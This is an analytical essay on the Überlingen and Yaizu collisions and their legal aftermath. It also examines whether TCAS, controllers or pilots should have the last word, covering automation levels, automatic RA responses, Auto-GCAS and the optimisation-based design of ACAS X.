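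In September 2007, the court convicted four Skyguide employees and acquitted the other four, including the resting controller. According to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* (2007), the three managers received suspended 12-month sentences and the project leader was fined 13,500 Swiss francs. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) adds 90 days in jail for the project leader, but this is probably a misreading of a fine set in daily units, since 90 units of 150 francs make 13,500.

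The court held that having two controllers on duty could have prevented the collision, and it blamed the managers for tolerating a practice incompatible with the safety rules. The managers had blamed the controllers' conduct. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports the judge's answer that none of them could use somebody else's failure to prevent the disaster as an excuse.

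In this case liability closely matched authority, since the managers, not the controller, decided how many people worked at night. The managers also had some warning. The BFU reports that after two incidents in which aircraft came too close while one controller was working alone, Swiss investigators and the Swiss regulator questioned the use of a single controller. The Zurich centre replied that the practice was common elsewhere, and nobody carried out an objective risk assessment. However, those incidents involved the approved procedure for a single controller, which had more safeguards than the night shift.

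Japan's courts, by contrast, convicted the controllers. Prosecutors charged the trainee who had given the wrong order off Yaizu and the instructor who had missed it, but not the 747's captain. The Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers in 2006. The High Court reversed this in 2008 and gave them suspended prison sentences for professional negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010. It reasoned that the captain's decision to descend against his RA did not break the link between the wrong order and the injuries, because the order had strongly influenced him. This reasoning about causes is persuasive, but the convictions left two controllers with criminal records for a slip that would probably have injured nobody if the captain, who had the final authority, had climbed.

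### Who paid for the collision

In July 2006 a German court in Konstanz ruled that Germany had to compensate Bashkirian Airlines, although no German controller had been handling either aircraft. According to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006), the court held that Germany had never effectively transferred the sovereign task of securing its airspace to Switzerland. Skyguide was therefore doing Germany's work, and Germany was liable for Skyguide's mistakes. The airline had claimed 2.6 million euros, mainly for the lost aircraft. It also wanted Germany to release it from claims by third parties such as the victims' families, according to AviationPros' *Germany to Pay Damages to Russian Airline for 2002 Collision*. The court did not yet set an amount.

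ICAO's standards require a formal agreement when one state hands air traffic services to another. Vrbaski (2012), in *Liability of Air Navigation Service Providers*, explains how the lack of a ratified agreement between Germany and Switzerland affected liability for the collision. German law makes the state primarily liable for its air traffic services, while Swiss law makes the service provider liable first and the state only for what the provider cannot pay. Without a ratified agreement, Germany could not redirect claimants to Skyguide, the Swiss provider. The two countries had signed one in October 2001, nine months before the collision, but it was still unratified when Vrbaski wrote. It would have let victims sue Germany in German courts and let Germany then recover the money from the Swiss side.

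Skyguide's insurer sued Bashkirian Airlines, arguing that the Tupolev's crew should have avoided the Boeing. The Konstanz court rejected the claim in September 2008. According to Expatica (2008), it held that "any error by the Russian pilot was completely insignificant" and gave no ground for shared liability. Germany's appeal against the 2006 ruling was still pending at the time.

That sentence is hard to reconcile with the BFU's report, which lists the manoeuvre against the RA as an immediate cause of the collision. The court may have been weighing fault rather than causes, since German law allows judges to disregard a small share of fault when another party's share is much larger. The crew's fault does look smaller given their ambiguous manuals. But the crew had the last chance to prevent the collision, and the German handbook warned against exactly what they did.

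A Spanish court heard claims against the manufacturers of TCAS. Vrbaski notes that the court applied US law, because the manufacturers were based in the US, and awarded far more than victims could have obtained under the law of a European state involved. The manufacturers had the least authority of anyone over what happened that night. The BFU had found that both units met the standard for version 7.0, and manufacturers cannot change the avoidance logic on their own, because aircraft from different makers have to coordinate their RAs. They did control their guide for pilots, in which they used the ambiguous word "backup" but also told crews to follow an RA without delay when it conflicted with a clearance, unless the crews invoked emergency authority.

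The courts were answering different legal questions, so their differing judgments are unsurprising. The managers in Bülach had failed in a duty of care, whereas Germany was liable because of a constitutional duty it could not give up. Captains had the widest formal authority in both events, yet none of these judgments held a pilot liable. All of them concern events that happened under the earlier wording of the rules. Today a court would find it harder to call a descent against an RA insignificant, because the crew would be breaking an explicit rule, not just choosing badly among several.

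The law on liability between airlines and air traffic control providers is also still developing. According to a 2026 case note on *Republic of Austria v. Austrian Airlines AG (Case C-408/24)*, the Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that European law protects airlines' economic rights when a provider fails to deliver its services. That ruling concerns lost business, but for accidents, Vrbaski finds that the European Union's rules on shared airspace do not settle who is liable or which country's courts decide.

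Vrbaski also regrets that national liability law does not provide for "just culture", the principle that controllers should be able to report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. The BFU found that, before any prosecution, some controllers in Zurich already suspected managers of using the internal reporting scheme to punish people, and that as a result it did not work as a confidential way of finding sources of error.

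## Who should have the last word?

Pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller disagrees. Whether that is the best rule depends partly on what "the last word" means, because the right to give an order, the ability to carry it out and responsibility for the result can belong to different parties.

### Authority, autonomy, ability and responsibility

Clancey and colleagues start from two definitions in the NASA research programme that funded their study. Authority is the right or power to control an aircraft, or to issue commands that change its path. Autonomy is a system's ability to operate without intervention by a pilot or controller. TCAS has a great deal of autonomy, since it tracks traffic, chooses a direction and coordinates with the other aircraft's computer on its own. On most aircraft, though, it can't move the controls.

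Clancey and colleagues then distinguish the authority to act from the authority to command. In their example of a door marked for authorised personnel only, one person may have the right to go through, and another may have the right to tell that person to do so. A captain has authority to act, while a controller has authority to command but can't touch the controls. The Tupolev's crew had to work out both whether they were allowed to leave their flight level and who was entitled to tell them to.

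Authority is separate from ability. The controller at Überlingen had the authority to order a descent, but his radar could not show him in time that the Boeing was descending too. TCAS had fresher data but could not act on it. Responsibility is different again because it concerns who must answer for the outcome, and courts can try a controller or a captain but not a computer. Clancey and colleagues cite So Young Kim's warning, in a 2011 dissertation on dividing work between people and machines, against holding people accountable for results they cannot control.

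They also argue that authority is a relation among people, not something one party holds. Rules help create it, but trust and immediate circumstances affect whether anyone acts on it. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished legal authority, which comes from rules and positions, from charismatic authority, which comes from the person. A controller has legal authority. But a Russian pilot interviewed for a television documentary about Überlingen said that a crew would naturally obey an urgent human voice over a flat mechanical one, and that kind of influence is closer to charismatic authority.

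The airline's documents named the man in the Tupolev's left seat as commander, while the aviation ministry's named the instructor in the right seat. In practice, the crew behaved as if the instructor was in charge.

In the control room, by contrast, the problem was that people did not use the authority they had. The controller was also the acting supervisor and could have recalled his colleague. The supervisor who went home could have told both controllers to stay until the technicians had finished. The system managers knew which equipment the work would affect, but assumed that explaining this was not their job. A rule about whom to obey in the last half minute would not have changed any of this.

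Clancey and colleagues conclude that the question of TCAS versus the controller is moot. Pilots have ultimate responsibility for safety, so they should treat both as sources of information and ask where the threat is. This view describes the Tupolev crew's problem well but understates what the rules now require. ICAO had removed most of the crew's discretion ten years before the study appeared. An RA now has legal authority in Weber's sense, although people granted that authority and answer for it. Treating an RA purely as information also ignores its main value, which is that the other crew receives a complementary one.

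### Ten levels of automation

Engineers often describe the division of work between people and computers with a scale that Thomas Sheridan developed in the 1970s. The National Research Council used a version of it in its study of air traffic control. The examples in the last column are approximate.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the decision | Avoiding traffic by eye |
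| 2 | Offers a full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | TCAS, with the pilot flying |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | TCAS, with the autopilot flying |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | |
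| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | |

A single scale of automation cannot show how the level differs between functions. The STCA, for example, detects conflicts automatically but leaves the solution entirely to the controller. The National Research Council therefore used separate scales for gathering information, choosing an action and carrying it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, also rated each function separately, and stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

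The scales still don't show whether a person may refuse what the computer offers, which matters for TCAS. A hand-flown RA was at level 4 in 2002 and remains there, although crews could then weigh it against the controller's order and are no longer allowed to. Jamieson and Skraaning question more broadly whether models of this kind describe how operators behave in complex systems.

The National Research Council used its scales to recommend that, in tasks with much uncertainty and risk, the computer should at most suggest a preferred action, unless the design protects people's vigilance, skills and ability to recover from failures. Most crews use TCAS exactly at that limit. In the same report, four years before the Überlingen collision, the panel urged designers to look for situations in which cooperating parties receive contradictory information.

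### The case for a fixed rule

Suppose that two aircraft are converging at the same altitude. TCAS tells one crew to climb, and a controller tells the same crew to descend. The other crew has an RA to descend and follows it with probability $p$. Of the crews who would not follow it, a share $s$ climb and the rest stay level. The main danger is that both aircraft move the same way, because the gap between them then hardly opens. The probability of this is

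$$P_{\text{controller}} = p \qquad\text{or}\qquad P_{\text{RA}} = (1-p)\,s$$

depending on whether the first crew follows the controller or the RA. The table gives the results in per cent.

| $p$ | First crew follows the controller | First crew follows the RA, $s = 0.1$ | First crew follows the RA, $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 2.5 | 25 |
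| 0.9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Following the controller instead of the RA becomes more dangerous as the other crew becomes more likely to obey its own RA. If the other crew obeys with probability $p$, and a disobedient crew flies the wrong way with probability $s$, following the RA is better whenever $p$ exceeds $s/(1+s)$. Even if every disobedient crew flew the wrong way, the RA would be the better choice once more than half of crews obeyed.

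Real crews are well past that point, despite their poor record. In EUROCONTROL's radar study, by the fairer of its two methods, about 70 per cent of crews with a climb or descend RA were responding in the right direction after eight seconds, and 3 or 4 per cent were going the wrong way. At those rates, a crew would move the same way as the other aircraft about 70 per cent of the time if it followed the controller, and about 4 per cent of the time if it followed its RA. The study covers all kinds of encounter, so crews who have also heard from a controller may behave differently, but the difference is wide enough that even a large error in these figures would not change the conclusion.

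The rule also raises $p$, the probability it relies on, if every crew knows that every other crew must obey. Obeying then becomes safer still. A crew that makes its own exceptions lowers $p$ for every crew it meets.

A rule that crews must always follow the controller would also coordinate them, provided that the controller instructed both. But a controller speaks to one crew at a time, while the two TCAS computers exchange their choices every second. The controller would also need to know that an RA was coming, and most controllers' screens don't show this.

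### Where the argument fails

The calculation assumes that the other aircraft has a working TCAS. If it doesn't, its crew has no RA to obey and $p$ has no meaning. TCAS still helps a great deal against such aircraft, but only through fresh data and a well-chosen direction. A controller who has told the unequipped aircraft to climb knows about the climb before TCAS can detect it.

It also fails if the controller has given both crews opposite orders and the other crew is following the controller. The last column of the table covers this case, with a low $p$ and an $s$ near 1. A crew on the same frequency might know this from hearing both instructions, but it would still be betting that the other crew will keep ignoring its RA.

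False data is not always a reason to follow the controller instead of TCAS. If an aircraft's transponder reports the wrong altitude, the controller's screen shows the same wrong altitude, so the controller is no better able to choose a direction. An attacker's false signals, however, could produce an RA against an aircraft that does not exist and never appears on the ground radar. Obeying that RA would usually cause only an unnecessary climb or descent of a few hundred feet and some alarm, but it could take the aircraft towards a real one.

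In each of these cases the RA may be wrong, but the crew would have only seconds to recognise the situation. This is a reason to keep the exceptions few and to tie them to things a crew can identify at once, as the present rules do with stall and ground-proximity warnings.

### What people know that TCAS does not

TCAS has no data on clearances, intentions, radio conversations or the terrain below. Clancey and colleagues add that it works with a fixed model of the world. It cannot detect that a controller has intervened between the TA and the RA, or explain to a hesitant crew why its order is better informed, as a human colleague who saw the Tupolev start to descend could have done.

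*Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), a manual from the controllers' federation IFATCA on designing technology for control rooms, argues that automation can work alone only where somebody controls every input, which is impossible in aviation. Designers cannot foresee every situation, so controllers improvise, and the manual cites the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki on the need for people who can "complete the design" when something unforeseen happens. It also warns against the "left-over" approach, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. The remaining tasks tend to be the rare and difficult ones, which people are then out of practice at handling.

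These are good arguments for keeping people in charge of air traffic, but they are weaker in the last 35 seconds. Knowing the crews' intentions helps a controller most while there is still time to change a heading or stop a climb early. Once both crews have RAs, the most important intention is whether each will follow its RA, and the controller has no more information about that than TCAS has. People also need time to notice that something is unusual before they can improvise, and little time is left by then.

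### Asking people to step in only when needed

In the 1990s, US planners proposed "free flight", under which pilots would choose their own routes and take more responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. Controllers would become traffic managers who stepped in only when something went wrong, an arrangement known as management by exception. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), examined whether people could do this job.

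They gathered four experienced controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher around a static picture of a future radar screen and gave them mock rulebooks for the new system. In the scenario, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude reporting had also failed, just after it reported starting a climb. The group had as much time as it wanted to agree on a response.

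One controller proposed taking all the incoming aircraft under direct control, five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and waste airspace. Asking every crew to announce its manoeuvres in advance would have flooded the controller with messages. Taking control of only the leading aircraft would have mixed two systems in the same airspace, which one controller thought could make things worse. A general warning would have helped little because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. In the end the group considered doing nothing, since the other pilots could see the aircraft on their collision avoidance displays.

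That last option was limited because, without altitude reports from the silent aircraft, TCAS could warn the other crews but not instruct them to manoeuvre.

Dekker and Woods describe the result as a double bind. Early on, the controller has too little evidence to justify restricting many aircraft. Once the evidence is clear, little time remains and the intervention has to be drastic. Experience may not help much, because controllers who intervene early can't tell whether it was necessary, while the fright of intervening late pushes them back towards acting early.

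Supporters of management by exception can reply that controllers would learn the new system, or that computers could flag the exceptions. Dekker and Woods accept that practice would help a little, but they think an alarm only shifts the problem to choosing a threshold, which will usually trigger the alarm too early or too late. They would rather the computer continuously showed how hard it is becoming to keep the situation under control, so that a person can ask questions and step in gradually.

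One small group working with unfamiliar rules can't show how often real controllers would get stuck. But its members failed to agree even without time pressure, which suggests that the task itself is difficult. The National Research Council reached a similar view of free flight and advised extreme caution before giving pilots more authority over separation.

The double bind also helps to explain Überlingen, where the controller intervened so late that the instruction conflicted with TCAS. The current rules forbid controllers to intervene once a crew has reported an RA, which removes half of the dilemma, but they don't address the seconds before the report. The TA gives crews the kind of early notice that Dekker and Woods recommend, but controllers don't receive it.

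### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

One remedy for late or weak crew responses is to let the autopilot respond instead. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) describes a mode the company has developed in which the autopilot flies the climb or descent while the crew monitors it and informs the controller. The mode is meant to prevent both wrong and excessive reactions.

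Botargues's *Airbus AP/FD TCAS Mode* explains that if the autopilot is on when an RA sounds, it flies the order. If the autopilot is off, the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the pilot's main display, shows how to reach the required vertical speed, and the pilot keeps the bars centred. If the flight director is also off, its bars reappear automatically. Pilots flying manually can therefore follow the bars, as they do on every flight, instead of reading a coloured scale.

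IFALPA, the pilots' federation, supports automatic responses to RAs on conditions set out in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)*. It wants pilots to be able to choose between the autopilot and flying by hand, the system to handle every kind of RA, and the manoeuvre to be large enough to resolve the conflict without straying too far from the clearance. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* lists the capability under industry best practice. *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from Europe's air traffic research programme SESAR, examines extending it beyond Airbus aircraft.

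The AP/FD TCAS mode is spreading slowly. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, all A350s and A380s have it, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. In September 2021, that was 33 per cent of A330s and 31 per cent of the A320 family.

The simulations described earlier allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If each crew has a one in ten chance of not responding, the risk ratio is about 4.1 per cent. Suppose a third of all aircraft flew their RAs automatically and without fail. The average chance of no response would drop to one in 15, and

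$$0.871 \times 1.6 + 0.124 \times 9.9 + 0.004 \times 100 \approx 3.1 \text{ per cent}$$

If every aircraft did so, the figure would be 1.6. This leaves out weak responses, which the autopilot should also correct, and any autopilot failures, which would count against it. The case for the mode rests mainly on the shortcomings of hand-flown responses, which Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* also emphasises. Testing it properly would require comparing recorded automatic and manual responses.

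Automatic responses would also strengthen the argument for the rule, because each one raises $p$ for the crew of the other aircraft. They would not end every conflict of authority, because the crew can disconnect the autopilot. The Tupolev's crew were doing so to follow the controller when their RA sounded. With the Airbus mode, they would have seen guidance bars for a climb, but they could have ignored them as they ignored the voice.

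Mixed fleets make it hard for pilots to rely on habit. General guidance from IATA tells crews to disengage the autopilot and fly the RA by hand. This is correct for most aircraft, but it defeats the purpose of having a mode that lets the autopilot fly the RA. A pilot may fly aircraft with and without this mode within one airline's A320 fleet.

The argument for an automatic response is stronger for an uncrewed aircraft. The order must travel by radio link to a pilot on the ground and the pilot's response must travel back, which uses up part of the few seconds TCAS allows for a reaction. If the link fails, the pilot cannot respond.

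### A fighter jet that takes control

The US Air Force has gone further with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. It is for pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

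Earlier systems only warned the pilot. According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, this was not enough because warnings were prone to false alarms, pilots did not always recognise them or recover correctly, and an unconscious pilot could not respond.

In order of priority, the designers required the system to do no harm, not to impede the mission, and to avoid the collision. They applied the second principle by having test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rate their anxiety. From this, the engineers measured how many seconds before impact an automatic recovery would stop annoying pilots. Their "nuisance budget" was the time between that point and the last moment at which a recovery could still clear the ground, and the system had to act within it. Two arrowheads on the pilot's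 display move together as that last moment approaches.

Auto-GCAS has a good record. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560 if the tests were representative. The system was on more than 600 F-16s by 2016. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes one early save. By 2020 the Air Force had credited the system with saving ten pilots in nine aircraft, according to *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

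Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so it works only if they accept it. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who most valued its lack of false alarms, followed by its reliability, the arrowheads and a manoeuvre that matched their own training. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that operational F-16 pilots generally received it well too. A survey of 142 such pilots, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), found that those who thought it useful were much more likely to use it. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots may rely on the system too much, flying more aggressively because they expect it to save them.

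Airliners can't simply copy this success. A fighter pulling 5 g can shift its path by 600 feet in about three seconds, while an airliner responding to an RA as TCAS assumes takes about 26 seconds, plus the crew's reaction time. TCAS must therefore act while it is still unclear whether the aircraft will collide, and most of its orders prove unnecessary, so it couldn't meet a limit on nuisance activations like the F-16's. Another aircraft, unlike a hillside, may also turn, climb or obey a controller.

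The same Air Force team has developed an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft and has combined the two for combat use. Weber calls the combination the first of its kind.

### When a machine may take over without asking

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses the term "traded control" for arrangements in which control passes back and forth between person and machine, as opposed to arrangements in which both act on the controls together. With Auto-GCAS, the machine starts the transfer. Inagaki and Sheridan have used a probability argument to defend such transfers against the common principle that a person must always have final authority.

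A simple version of the reasoning compares two kinds of loss. Let $D$ be the probability that the danger is real when the alarm sounds, $N$ the probability that the person would fail to act in time, $C$ the harm of an accident and $H$ the harm of an unnecessary takeover. If a takeover reliably prevents the accident, it is worthwhile when

$$D\,N\,C > (1-D)\,H$$

For a fighter seconds from the ground with an unconscious pilot, $D$ and $N$ are both close to 1, and the takeover is clearly justified. For an airliner, $D$ is small. If one RA in a thousand prevented an accident, and one crew in ten failed to respond, the takeover would be justified if an accident were more than about 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre. An accident that kills everyone aboard two airliners easily meets that test, provided that unnecessary manoeuvres almost never cause accidents. The result therefore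 depends on $H$, and especially on how often an automatic climb would take the aircraft towards a third aircraft.

Civil aviation already has one system that takes over in this way. In December 2025 Garmin's Autoland made its first real emergency landing, near Denver, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure and controllers could not reach its two pilots. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports that the system chose the approach, radioed the tower and landed. The owner said that the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The pilots still had final authority and chose to leave the system in control.

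SESAR sorts automation into levels, and at the highest the machine carries out the whole task. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, the regulator, uses three levels for artificial intelligence: assisting people, teaming with them, and advanced automation. IFATCA rejects such scales because they treat removing the person as the goal. It wants designers to plan for people and technology working as one system, with a person always in control.

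Taken literally, that condition would rule out Auto-GCAS, which saves pilots when they are not in control. IFATCA is easier to agree with on responsibility. It argues that only people can answer for consequences, and that designers, managers and politicians share this responsibility with the operator. If an autopilot flies an RA into a third aircraft, the people who designed and approved the mode will have had years to object to it, and the crew only a few seconds.

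## What changes when the logic is computed by optimisation?

Whether a pilot or an autopilot flies an RA, TCAS chooses it using rules that engineers wrote by hand. ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, uses a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. Its designers describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and score how bad each outcome would be, and the computer finds the orders with the lowest expected score.

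### Why the hand-written rules became hard to change

Because the TCAS rules depend on each other, even a small change needs extensive analysis. Version 7.1 made only a few changes, but *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that developing and validating it took nearly six years.

Meanwhile traffic grew denser, and TCAS gave more and more RAs to aircraft that were flying normally. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) breaks down more than four years of US monitoring data. About half of the RAs came from aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically while the pilots kept each other in sight. Another 12 per cent came from approaches to parallel runways.

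The rules are also designed for the kinds of error that transponder measurements have. Most aircraft now broadcast their satellite-derived position every second through a system called ADS-B, which is more precise. TCAS can use these broadcasts to follow distant traffic, but it returns to transponder replies well before it issues an RA.

### From rules to a table

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action taken and chance. In the version for airliners, five variables describe the state: the relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the current advisory. Distance, bearing and speed are not separate variables, because a vertical advisory cannot change them and the time to loss of separation summarises them.

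The possible actions are the advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16, plus "clear of conflict". The model also assigns probabilities to what happens next. According to Katz and colleagues, it assumes that the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random and that the crew has some chance of starting to respond in each second.

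Finally, each outcome has a cost. A near collision costs a great deal. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA costs a little, and an RA that demands a large change of vertical speed costs more than a mild one. The expected cost of action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

This is the Bellman equation. $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows, and the last term is the future cost if the system chooses the best action again a second later.

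The computer solves the equation backwards from the moment of closest approach, when the costs are known because the aircraft either have a near collision or don't. It uses these to calculate the costs one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on, for every combination of altitudes and speeds on a grid. In the 2012 version this took about ten minutes on one processor thread and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

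In flight, the system only has to look up the answer. Its sensors do not give an exact position, so it keeps a set of possible states, each with a weight $w_i$ that reflects its probability, and averages their costs:

$$\hat{Q}(a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q(s_i,a)$$

The optimised logic averages each action's penalty over the possible positions of the other aircraft, then picks the action with the lowest average. Suppose the other aircraft is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below. A climb has a penalty of 40 if the aircraft is above and 2 if it is below, so the average is 21, and a descent has the same average. If waiting has a penalty of 10 in both cases, the system waits. TCAS works from a single best estimate of the position, so it would have to treat the aircraft as either above or below.

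ACAS X still uses some rules. When it looks up the costs of each action, it adds further costs to discourage descents near the ground, and very large costs to any manoeuvre that conflicts with a message from the other aircraft's computer. With several intruders, it works out the costs against each one separately and chooses the action whose highest cost against any intruder is lowest. This replaces the TCAS rules for combining conflicting RAs, though ACAS X still analyses the aircraft in pairs.

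### Alert now or wait a second?

A toy example shows how the assumed pilot response affects the decision. Two level aircraft are 16 seconds from closest approach at nearly the same altitude. If nobody acts, there is a 10 per cent chance of a near collision, and one second from now their tracks will show whether it will happen. The penalty is 1,000 for a near collision and 1 for an RA. The RA works if the crew starts to manoeuvre at least six seconds before closest approach, enough time to gain about 110 feet at the standard rate. An RA now leaves the crew ten seconds to start, and an RA one second later leaves nine.

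If a crew that has not yet responded starts in any given second with probability $p$, the chance that it has still not started after $n$ seconds is $(1-p)^n$. The expected costs are

$$\text{alert now: } 1 + 0.1 \times 1000\,(1-p)^{10} \qquad \text{wait: } 0.1 \times \left(1 + 1000\,(1-p)^{9}\right)$$

| Crew | Alert now | Wait one second | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: two seconds on average ($p = 0.5$) | 1.10 | 0.30 | Wait |
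| Slow: five seconds on average ($p = 0.2$) | 11.7 | 13.5 | Alert now |
| Always exactly five seconds | 1.00 | 0.10 | Wait |

With a prompt crew, waiting is better because it avoids nine out of ten unnecessary RAs and adds almost no risk. With a slow crew, the lost second matters more than the unnecessary RAs. The last row uses the delay that TCAS assumes. Its average is the same as the slow crew's, but waiting is better because a crew that always takes five seconds never runs out of time. Waiting is dangerous with slow crews because 13 per cent of them have not started to respond after nine seconds.

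The costs matter as much as the probabilities. If a near collision were assigned a cost of 10,000, an immediate RA would have a slightly lower cost even with the prompt crew, at 1.98 against 2.05. Nobody can derive such a number from physics. The ACAS X team adjusted its costs over 15 months and nine versions of the logic, and Katz and colleagues list the FAA, the European research programme, manufacturers and pilots' associations among those whose preferences the balance should reflect. People therefore still decide how many unnecessary RAs are worth accepting to avoid one near collision, but they do so years before the encounter and in explicit numbers.

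### A crew that never responds

ACAS X's assumption about pilots is more realistic than that of TCAS, since only 13 per cent of the responses recorded around Boston were as TCAS assumes. Its weakness, in the simple form above, is that a crew that has ignored an RA for ten seconds is assumed to be as likely to respond in the next second as a crew that has just received one. The Tupolev's instructor had decided to follow the controller, but under this model his crew would count only as slow to respond.

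The system looks up the costs again every second from the aircraft's measured movement. If a crew told to climb is still descending, the expected cost of keeping the original RA rises until a reversal has a lower one. At a public hearing on the January 2025 collision near Washington between a regional jet and an army helicopter, Wes Olson of MIT Lincoln Laboratory said that ACAS X could handle unexpected manoeuvres better. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* suggests that this might have been a crucial advantage off Yaizu.

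That is plausible, but ACAS X, like TCAS, has no data on what the controller has said. It may recover better from a conflict between the controller's instruction and the RA, but it does not prevent the conflict, and the crew must still follow the RA.

### How it compares with TCAS

The first detailed comparison dates from 2012. In simulations, ACAS X reduced the risk ratio from 8.96 to 4.80 per cent, a cut of 46 per cent. Kochenderfer and colleagues also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert:

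| Situation | RAs from TCAS | RAs from ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| Levelling off 1,000 feet apart | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |
| Other | 36,792 | 29,144 | −21% |
| All | 88,474 | 58,549 | −34% |

Kochenderfer and colleagues give the overall reduction as 40 per cent, but their counts produce that figure only when the parallel approaches are left out. ACAS X did worse on those approaches because the designers had not included them in the model, and the optimisation accounts only for situations in the model.

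By 2013, further tuning had lowered ACAS X's risk ratio to 1.48 per cent, against 3.60 for TCAS in the same simulations. Holland and colleagues report that the induced part fell from 1.62 to 0.81 per cent and the unresolved part from 1.90 to 0.67, so the system itself induced more than half of the remaining near collisions. ACAS X also issued 28 per cent fewer orders to climb or descend, and fewer than half as many reversals and RAs that took an aircraft through the other's altitude. The first three versions had issued more climbs and descents than TCAS, until the designers increased the penalty for such orders.

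The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported in 2026 that ACAS X cuts nuisance alerts by 65 per cent and collision risk by 20 per cent. The safety gain is much smaller than in the 2013 figures. The designers may have traded some of it for fewer alerts, or the later tests may have used harder encounters. In either case, the reduction in nuisance alerts is now the larger benefit. It could also improve safety if pilots respond more readily to rarer alerts, but as the European radar data showed, that link remains unproven.

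ACAS X was quieter than TCAS in a 2012 example where two aircraft were due to level off 500 feet apart. TCAS told one crew to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, reversed this to a climb two seconds later, and then told them to level off. ACAS X issued only "Do not descend", and the crew probably didn't intend to descend anyway.

During development, test crews also flew the system through 279 scripted encounters in two campaigns, which gave the designers pilots' opinions on the alerts and exposed several faults. Ordinary pilots then flew it across the United States for nine months in airline-style operations, which led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking software. Katz and colleagues, who describe these tests, report no measurements of how controllers reacted. If the simulations are right, controllers should see fewer unexpected climbs and descents, but they will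 learn of an RA in the same ways as before.

### What the crew notices, and whether anyone can explain an order

An airline pilot would notice little difference. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and Aerospace America, a magazine for engineers, describes it as a software upgrade that runs on the same computer, antennas and displays. The crew hears the same "Traffic, traffic" and receives the same kinds of vertical order. The upgrade is somewhat larger on aircraft that lack a receiver for ADS-B broadcasts, because ACAS X requires one. Aircraft with ACAS Xa and aircraft with TCAS coordinate through the same messages, which is necessary because both systems will be in use for decades.

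Engineers can reproduce any ACAS X order exactly. The published standard for TCAS describes the logic in pseudocode, and the one for ACAS X includes working computer code. Given the recorded measurements, an investigator can recover the score the logic gave each alternative and see how close the decision was. But the investigator can't explain the order with a single rule, such as "the vertical gap was below 600 feet", because each score is an average over an enormous number of possible futures.

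Patterns in the table can still be explained. People who had worked on TCAS for years were surprised that ACAS X sometimes delays an RA when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. Plots of the table showed where this happened, and the reason was that, as in the example above, a short wait can show which aircraft will end up higher. The difference hardly matters to the crew, because neither system explains an RA to them and they would have no time to consider an explanation.

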